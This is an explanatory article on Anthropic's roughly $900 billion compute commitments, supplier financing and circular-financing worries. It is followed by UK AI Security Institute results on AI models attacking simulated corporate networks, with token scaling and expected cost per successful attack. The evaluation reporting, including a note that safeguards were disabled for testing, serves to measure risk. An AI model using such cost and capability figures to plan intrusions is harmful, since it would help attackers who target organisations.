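If Nvidia and the memory makers raise prices, model providers will pay much of the increase the next time they sign a compute contract. Anthropic has tried to protect itself by running its models on rival chips, signing long contracts and arranging its own data centres. In return, it has promised its suppliers about $900 billion, much of which it will owe even if its customers leave.

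### Running the same models on four kinds of chip

Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia and AMD, as well as Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU, which those cloud companies design themselves. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent years building software that assigns each job to a chip and a cloud company.

Suppose a job costs $100 on Nvidia chips and $90 on Google's TPUs. A provider whose models run only on Nvidia chips must pay $100, while one that can use either can pay $90 or use the cheaper offer to bargain with Nvidia. TPUs carry no Nvidia markup, though Google and its chip supplier Broadcom add their own markups.

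Anthropic is buying enough TPUs to make the threat of switching chips credible. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. It puts Anthropic's demand for Broadcom's products at 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, based on Broadcom's comments to investors. But switching chips doesn't reduce a model provider's dependence on memory makers, because all four kinds of chip need high-bandwidth memory.

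### Payments that don't depend on use

Anthropic has promised minimum payments to the three largest clouds (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a looser arrangement with SpaceX.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
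| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum. If Anthropic has bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by 2036, it must still pay the remaining $30 billion of its $110 billion minimum. Anthropic therefore gains less from being able to move work between chips. While its spending at Google is below the minimum, moving a job to Amazon does not reduce what it owes Google. The ability to switch is most valuable before Anthropic signs a contract, or for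 work beyond the minimum.

If spread evenly over the contracts' terms, the three minimums total about $34 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on all its compute.

In May, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX was worth nearly $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The deal has since grown, and once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's whole monthly compute bill in the third quarter. If Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, it would pay SpaceX at most about $22 billion from December on. But SpaceX can also give notice, so if rents rise, it can threaten to leave unless Anthropic pays more, a threat Google and Amazon can't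 make.

### Anthropic Direct

The three big cloud providers sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could serve their own needs first and learn about its business from the compute it orders. It has therefore started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

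In the hypothetical $100 payment at the start of the supply chain, the cloud company kept $10 of the $50 it received, so a provider that leases its chips and buildings directly could save up to a fifth of its compute bill, minus whatever its partners charge. The provider also takes over the cloud company's risk that the chips and buildings will sit idle.

Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that Anthropic commits to buildings before chips, so it can choose the chips when a building is ready. But some of the power and data-centre contracts last 20 years. They have annual price increases, require Anthropic to pay for compute even if it doesn't use it, and pass on fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic's leases for Broadcom equipment last five years, so a power contract could outlast several generations of chips.

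Little of this appears as spending on equipment. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but as of June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started.

### Why the published totals differ

The first version of the prospectus left the total blank, so journalists and analysts added up the commitments in different ways.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
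|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028–2031 |
| About $637 billion | October 26 | Compute agreements described in the first filing |
| Up to $750 billion | October 26 | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | October 28 | A broad estimate of compute commitments |
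| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same, updated |

Forlini gives the lowest total, and The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* gives the next lowest. Kahn (2026) gives the $750 billion figure in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, and Mowshowitz gives the $800 billion figure. Rijo reports the $895.4 billion figure from Anthropic's amended filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the latest figure.

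The October and November totals differ mostly because they use different definitions. Global Data Center Hub reports $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases at June 30, the $321.4 billion of leases, and about $245 billion of obligations that Anthropic added later. These sum to $832 billion, although the categories overlap. Mowshowitz's estimate is close to that, while the $417 billion in the lowest total is too small to include all the purchases and leases. New deals also explain some of the difference. For example, Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

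Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but that date must be wrong. Anthropic signed most of these deals in 2026. At the end of 2025, purchase commitments were only $54.6 billion, and leases that hadn't started were about $50.2 billion.

The $900.9 billion is the best total for what Anthropic has signed. It is spread over two decades, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. It excludes the estimated TPU purchases for 2028–2031, which depend on delivery, price and other conditions and would bring the total to roughly $1.03–1.05 trillion.

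### When revenue falls 30% short

Suppose a provider plans for $100 billion of revenue next year, with $50 billion of compute costs and $35 billion of other costs, but customers buy 30% less than it expected.

| $ billion | Plan | Compute falls with sales | Compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Compute | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Other costs | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Operating income | 15 | 0 | −15 |
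| Revenue-to-compute ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Because its compute payments are fixed, the provider would have to cut its other costs by 43% to break even. It could use the idle chips for research, but that wouldn't bring in revenue in time to cover this year's costs. It could try to rent them out if its contracts allow, but prices would probably be low because other providers would likely have spare chips too.

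Fixed payments cause this damage only when customers use fewer tokens. If revenue falls 30% because a price war cut prices 30%, customers still want the same number of tokens. The provider then needs all $50 billion of compute and loses $15 billion, however flexible its contracts are.

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow a lot to cover its actual commitments. The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. If those payments were its entire compute bill and other costs stayed at 45% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $129 billion of revenue over those 12 months to break even. Revenue would have to grow about 27% a quarter to reach that total, compared with 47% in the third quarter.

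If revenue came in 30% below $129 billion and Anthropic couldn't cut any costs, it would lose about $39 billion. It could afford that, since Sean reports $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. A longer slump would be much harder to survive, because the commitments average at least $117 billion a year from October 2027 through the end of 2030.

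Anthropic's customers have promised far less. At the end of June, they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices if they sign for several years with a minimum spend. These discounts move some of the risk to customers but reduce Anthropic's margin.

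In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. He said this before Anthropic signed most of its current commitments, so it is weak evidence of how cautious those commitments are. Amodei also said that buying too little compute sends customers to competitors. Anthropic has already bought too little in advance, and the expensive short-term compute it bought as a result helped push it into a loss in the third quarter.

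### Suppliers as lenders and shareholders

Several suppliers help Anthropic pay for what they sell it. The most direct arrangement is with Broadcom, which agreed in March to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or IOUs, as payment for leased equipment. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom never hands over cash, and that Anthropic can issue a note instead of paying the quarterly rent in cash. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period, and each quarter's interest adds to the debt.

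If Anthropic covers $1 billion of rent this way and repays nothing for five years, it will owe $1.56 billion, or $1.90 billion if the interest rate is 13%. If the whole $42 billion were outstanding, a year's interest would be about $3.9 billion. The financing lets Anthropic keep its cash for longer but raises the total it pays for the same chips.

Broadcom also reassures other lenders. Because Anthropic has a short history, lenders want a high return for financing equipment that only it will use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Broadcom and Google agree to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or its data-centre partner Fluidstack stops paying. Their guarantee makes the loans cheaper without either supplier advancing money, and both earn more when Anthropic installs more TPUs.

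The cloud providers have mainly bought shares. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, partly tied to revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares in April and offered another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for compute capacity. Amazon would therefore invest more as Anthropic takes on more of the compute it has agreed to buy.

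The suppliers that hold shares in Anthropic get a share of its future profits, but have little formal say in how it earns them. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

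Owning shares in a model provider also slightly reduces a supplier's incentive to overcharge it. If a cloud company owns 12% of a provider and charges it an extra $100, the provider's profit falls by $100 and the cloud company's share of that profit falls by $12, so the cloud company still gains $88.

### OpenAI's agreements

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. It takes contracts at face value, including upper limits, so its Anthropic total differs from the $900.9 billion in the prospectus. OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft.

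AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could exit its commitments more easily than Anthropic could. OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic for each dollar it spends on compute.

OpenAI also deals directly with chip companies. In October 2025, it agreed with Broadcom to install 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs itself. Designing its own chips lets OpenAI avoid a chip designer's full markup, but it has to pay for the design work even if the chip turns out badly. Anthropic mostly leaves that risk to Google and Amazon.

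With AMD, the shares go in the opposite direction. When OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips that same month, AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages, as it installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets. At the highest target, $600 a share, the full award would be worth $96 billion. AMD's shareholders are in effect giving OpenAI a discount on the chips, but the discount is large only if AMD does well.

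Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In early 2026, a $30 billion share purchase replaced that plan. Nvidia had also pledged up to $10 billion to Anthropic in November 2025. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion alongside Nvidia, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

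### Is the financing circular?

Critics call such deals circular financing, because the money a supplier gives a customer comes back to the supplier as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a model provider, which spends it all on compute from a cloud company. If the cloud company spends 60% of that on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $6 billion of sales and, at a 75% gross margin, $4.5 billion of gross profit. It has then acquired $10 billion of shares for a net cost of $5.5 billion. But investors may mistake the $6 billion of sales for demand that would exist without Nvidia's money.

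In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia denied that it relies on financing its customers to increase its revenue. It wrote that the companies it backs raise most of their money elsewhere and earn their revenue mainly from customers other than Nvidia. It put its investments over the previous nine months at about 3% of its revenue. Its investments in model developers have since reportedly reached nearly $50 billion, equal to about 12% of the revenue Nvidia expects this fiscal year. The investments are no longer small, but even if all of that money came back as chip orders within the year, most of Nvidia's sales would still come from elsewhere.

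Anthropic now pays for most of its compute with customers' money, because its revenue is well above its compute costs. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, so it had used up very little of what the suppliers and others had put in. But some of its revenue comes from the same clouds, which buy Anthropic's models for their own use and products. The charge that suppliers finance their own sales fits OpenAI better, since it depends more on investors to pay for compute, and fits Broadcom's notes best, because there the supplier finances the sale directly.

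The Bank of England is more concerned about how losses could spread. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to a Reuters report, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank warned that close financial links within the industry make trouble in one part more likely to reach the others, even if each contract makes sense by itself.

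Company filings support the complaint about opacity. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, of which both sides named only four. Akamai, which runs a global network of servers, disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but the prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

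### Who loses if demand disappoints, and who gains if it doesn't

Anthropic's shareholders would take the first losses, including the public investors who bought shares in November. If Anthropic could no longer pay, its suppliers would be next. Broadcom would hold unpaid notes and owe money on its guarantees. Google could lose minimum payments, the value of its Anthropic shares and the cost of its own guarantees at the same time. SpaceX has the least protection, because its contract lets Anthropic leave on 90 days' notice, which could leave SpaceX with unused chips. Developers with 20-year contracts would own power plants that had lost the customer they were built for.

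Nvidia has already been paid for the chips it has delivered. It would lose future orders and much of the value of its investments, and it would still owe memory makers and other suppliers for parts it had promised to buy.

If demand is stronger than expected, who gains depends on whether the provider has spare capacity. Suppose the provider that planned for $100 billion of revenue earns $130 billion. If it can serve the extra customers with compute it has already paid for, its operating income triples from $15 billion to $45 billion. If its chips are already full, it needs 30% more compute, which would cost $15 billion at its contract price or $22.5 billion at a 50% premium. At the premium, suppliers receive 75 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, close to the 80 cents per dollar of revenue growth that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter.

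Cloud companies gain from both their contracts with model providers and their shares in them. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Broadcom earns interest as well as its margin on equipment. Nvidia benefits whichever model provider wins the most customers, as long as that provider still runs its models on Nvidia's chips.

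## UK government tests of how far extra tokens improve AI cyberattacks

Model providers can pay for the compute they have promised to buy only if customers keep finding uses for more tokens. Hacking is one of the few kinds of work where researchers have measured the effect of extra tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models on cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practice attacks) and records how far each model gets as its token budget grows.

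### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A model starts inside the network with no passwords and must complete 32 steps without help to reach a protected database.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. The person running the model needed no special skill for this.

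The best single run reached step 22, about two-thirds of the way through the attack's steps. The researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so the remaining steps must be harder on average. In later reports, the institute put the whole attack at 20 hours. On a second range, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

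There is less evidence on large token budgets than on model generations. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* averages 10 or 15 runs for several models at up to 10 million tokens, but only five at up to 100 million. It has no GPT-4o runs beyond 10 million.

### Log-linear scaling

The researchers describe the improvement as log-linear, which means that multiplying the budget by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of steps. The 59% gain appears to be Opus 4.6's, because the institute later reported that this model averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens. If so, ten times the tokens took it from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. With a budget of T million tokens, the average number of steps is then

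9.8 + 5.8 × log₁₀(T/10),

or about 1.7 more steps for every doubling. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, or 85 cents per million tokens.

| Token budget | Average steps | Cost of the run | Cost of each step added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 | $8.50 | |
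| 20 million | 11.5 | $17 | $5 |
| 40 million | 13.3 | $34 | $10 |
| 80 million | 15.0 | $68 | $19 |
| 160 million (beyond the tests) | 16.8 | $136 | $39 |

Each time the budget doubles, the price of completing another step also doubles. On this curve, Opus 4.6 would need about 67 billion tokens, costing $57,000, to complete all 32 steps on average. The curve is unlikely to hold that far, but it shows why using a better model is usually a cheaper way to make progress than increasing the budget. At a fixed budget, Opus 4.6 completes 8.1 more steps than GPT-4o. Gaining another 8.1 steps with Opus 4.6 would take about 25 times as many tokens.

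Log-linear scaling can also keep a customer's spending constant when token prices change. Suppose a security team is testing its own network and values each extra step at $20. At a budget of T million tokens, one more million adds about 2.5/T steps, worth $50/T. The team should stop buying when that value falls to the price of 85 cents per million tokens, which happens at about 59 million tokens and a bill of $50. If the price halves, the team buys twice as many tokens and still spends $50, so its price elasticity of demand is exactly −1. This applies only if partial progress is worth something, because an attacker who gains nothing from half an attack cares about the chance of finishing.

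Some models reach a plateau. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The AI Security Institute couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going, but in either case more tokens would have achieved little.

### Models that finished the attack

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it averaged 22. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports higher success rates for both models in May, after the institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, the UK institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model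 that was about to be released for download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished once and averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5, early version | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
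| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
| December | Claude Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 2 of 10 |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Doing Life | 3 of 10 |

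Ten runs are too few to show small differences reliably. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would succeed three or fewer times in about a quarter of ten-run tests, and six or more times in about another quarter. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 successes to 6 could therefore be chance, although the newer version also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

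Zero Energy is a harder range. The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through it for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls. OpenAI's two Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

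On December 8, the AI Security Institute published results from several newer ranges. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, while Mythos 5 is a restricted Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the Zero Energy range.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

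Ranges are expensive to build, so the AI Security Institute also uses many shorter hacking exercises that each test one skill. Its study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raised the limit on these exercises to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Models from before November 2025 gained less from high limits than newer ones did.

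In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* compared tokens with human working time on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. For each task, the researchers took the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it and plotted them against the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was a power law:

tokens = k × (human hours)ᵃ,

where k is a constant and the exponent a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens.

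If a task's value to the customer rises in proportion to the human time saved, and token use rises no faster than that, longer tasks are at least as good a bargain as short ones. Demand for compute can then grow as models become able to do longer tasks. In a separate test by Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens, which would cost $1,000 at $1 per million, on rebuilding software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

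The power law describes the successes that used the fewest tokens, and reliable success takes more. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks of about 2 hours. With 50 million, this rose to about 14 hours, so 20 times as many tokens increased the task length only sevenfold. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the set in May took 12 hours. The extra tokens needed for reliable success may also explain why the study's rule of thumb rises much faster than an exponent of 1.0 allows. The rule is that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions, but with an exponent of 1.0, a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

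Extra tokens help much less with medical questions. Every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of health-care answers, while going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. The AI Security Institute suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. A model answering a medical question usually gets no such feedback. If that explanation is right, demand for very long runs will come mainly from work with quick, reliable checks, such as hacking, where a model can tell whether its attempt to break in worked.

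### What a run costs

The institute estimated that a 100-million-token range run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The Opus figure works out to $0.85 per million tokens, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of $0.99 for its own coding agents, which also mostly re-read cached text.

These estimates use the prices each model's developer advertised in July. The AI Security Institute ran the open-weight models on other companies' services, so it may have paid different prices. It also compared costs on hacking exercises that both models in a pair solved every time, and the open-weight models were much cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

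*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) gives a far higher figure of $12,500 for one Mythos Preview attempt. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) points out that this is what 100 million tokens would cost if all were output, at $125 per million. Most were input, which cost $25 per million or less, so $12,500 is an upper limit. At Opus 4.6's output price of $25 per million, the same method gives $2,500, about 30 times the institute's estimate.

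Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so a run with a similar mix of tokens would have cost about $425. This estimate is rough because Mythos may produce more or fewer output tokens per input token than Opus. Anthropic has since listed Mythos 5 at $10 for input and $50 for output, which would lower the cost of the same run to about $170.

### Expected cost per success

The cost of a successful attack matters more to an attacker than the cost of one attempt. The expected cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. Testers estimate it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives an example in which a model solved a challenge in 1.7% of runs, at an average cost of $3.81 per run. Even at that low success rate, the expected cost per success is $224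 ($3.81 divided by 0.017), which many criminals could afford.

The cost per success has to include the failed runs. In that example, each successful run cost only $2.87 because the model stopped once it reached the goal. That figure understates the cost per success by a factor of 78.

| Model and range | Cost per run | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, The Last Ones | $1.19 | 0 of 10 | No successes |
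| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | $46 | 0 of 10 | No successes |
| Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | $85 | 0 of 10 | No successes |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | About $425 | 3 of 10 | About $1,400 |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | About $425 | 6 of 10 | About $700 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | $429 | 11 of 11 | About $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | $168 | 12 of 12 | About $168 |

The Mythos figures depend on the rough estimate of $425. Using the $12,500 ceiling instead would raise the April result from about $1,400 to almost $42,000. The Astra costs are medians, so the averages could be higher if a few runs were unusually long.

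DeepSeek V4-Pro's low cost of $1.19 per attempt matters only if the model can sometimes complete the full attack. Its true success rate is probably close to zero, because it got even less far than GLM-5.2, which stalled around step 11. Ten failures alone don't rule out a higher rate, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about 5% of tests. At a 26% success rate, DeepSeek's cost per success would be under $5.

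The token budget also affects the cost per success. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million, success rises log-linearly between those points, and every run uses its whole budget. The cost per success is then $40 at 2 million tokens, $39 at 4 million, $76 at 16 million and $167 at 50 million, so an attacker would spend less per success on many short runs than on a few long ones. On difficult tasks, the institute and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell at first and then rose as extra tokens went into runs that had already gone wrong. Short runs don't work, however, when the task itself is long. By July, no model had completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens.

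Better models can quickly reduce the cost of an attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The time fell by 64% and the cost by 61%, which suggests that the newer model needed less work to succeed. The newer model's cheapest run cost about $50. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar change one generation earlier, on real software instead of simulated networks. At equal token prices, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a new model needs fewer tokens per attack, the provider and its chip suppliers earn less from each attack, and less overall unless customers run more of them.

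*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. It isn't clear whether this includes the cost of failed attempts. If it doesn't, and failed runs on Doing Life cost as much as successful ones, then three successes in ten attempts put the expected cost per success at $140.

### Who earns the money

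In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most about $18 on serving compute for every $100 of revenue. At that rate, when a customer buys an $85 run of Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, about $15 goes to the owners of the chips, and Anthropic has $70 left to spend on research, staff and everything else. Anthropic earns the same revenue from the run whether the customer is an attacker or a security team.

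The $46 for GLM-5.2 is what its developer charges for its own paid service, so it includes any margin the developer earns. A customer who downloads the model pays the developer nothing. The AI Security Institute describes such models as available "only at the cost of compute", but that cost depends heavily on how busy the user keeps the chips.

Renting a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for a 15-hour attack would cost $1,302 at the late-November index price of $10.85 per chip-hour, far more than GPT-6.2 Astra's $168. If the server could handle 50 attacks at once, each would cost about $26. A paid service shares its chips among many customers in the same way. DeepSeek's $1.19 would rent a single B300 for less than seven minutes, so a lone user renting a server could hardly match that price.

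| How the customer runs the model | Cost of one run | Model developer receives, after compute | Chip owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's service | $85 | About $70 | About $15 |
| Open-weight model on a rented server, one run at a time | $1,302 | $0 | $1,302 |
| Open-weight model on a rented server, 50 runs at once | $26 | $0 | $26 |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own chips | Electricity and wear | $0 | No new payment |

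The cloud company receives the whole payment when an attack runs on rented chips. If the customer owns the chips, Nvidia and the memory makers earn nothing from an extra attack until the customer needs more hardware. When rents are high, the customer also gives up income, because it could have rented the eight chips to somebody else for $1,302 over those 15 hours.

### Simulated networks and real ones

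No defenders monitor the network in The Last Ones, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. NIST therefore concludes only that a model which completes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it and gives it initial access.

Zero Energy removes the planted route and adds automated security controls, but it has no security team to respond. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The network is smaller than most companies' and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse this work, so a member of the public who paid $168 would not get the same result. However, Thesis9 notes that the institute calls the results "a floor,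 not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this one network required.

Defenders would limit how much an attacker gains by repeatedly attacking the same target. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting a security team that then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited money, the attacker's chance of ever getting in is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. At $425 an attempt, an attacker who can move on to other similar targets still pays about $1,400 per success on average. Irregular therefore considers expected cost most useful for criminals who attack many organisations at once, and much less useful for a government that wants to enter one particular network unnoticed.

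The institute has published one exercise closer to real conditions. Crosley describes how a model attacked a staging copy of the institute's research platform, with the same detection systems as the live version, and found a five-step way in for under £150 of tokens. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the activity as abnormal. A single exercise can't show how often a real security team would catch such an attack in time.

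These dollar figures will quickly go out of date as token prices and chip rents change. Irregular recommends publishing token counts alongside prices so that anyone can recalculate the cost of an attack at current token prices.

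## Whether defenders must outspend attackers

In April 2026, when the UK institute published its first Mythos Preview results, Breunig argued from them that to make a system safe, its owners must spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. He wrote that "you win by paying more" and compared this to proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses to decide who adds the next entries to its ledger. Computers guess numbers until one guess passes a test, and whoever can afford the most guesses wins most often.

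The argument depends on four claims:

1. More tokens find more flaws.
2. The returns do not run out, so whichever side stops first falls behind.
3. Attackers and defenders get about the same result for each dollar.
4. Defenders fix the flaws they find before attackers use them.

The institute's tests only indirectly support the claim that models find more flaws when they use more tokens. The tests measured how far models got through simulated networks, not how many unknown flaws the models found in real software.

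### Whether the returns run out

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, thinks proof of work is the wrong comparison. In proof of work, a computer that keeps guessing numbers will eventually find one that passes the test. But a program has a limited number of states, and a model has a limited number of useful ways to explore them. After enough runs, he argues, spending more tokens only repeats earlier searches, and the model's intelligence becomes the limit.

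His example is an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. To identify it, a model has to connect a missing check, an arithmetic overflow and a branch of code that the program enters when it shouldn't. The weak models he tried sometimes flagged a piece of the problem without explaining why the pieces were dangerous together. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false claims but still couldn't find the real flaw.

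Suppose each run of a model has probability p of finding a particular flaw. If the defender makes D runs and the attacker then makes A runs with the same model, the chance that the attacker finds the flaw after the defender missed it is

(1 − p)ᴰ × [1 − (1 − p)ᴬ].

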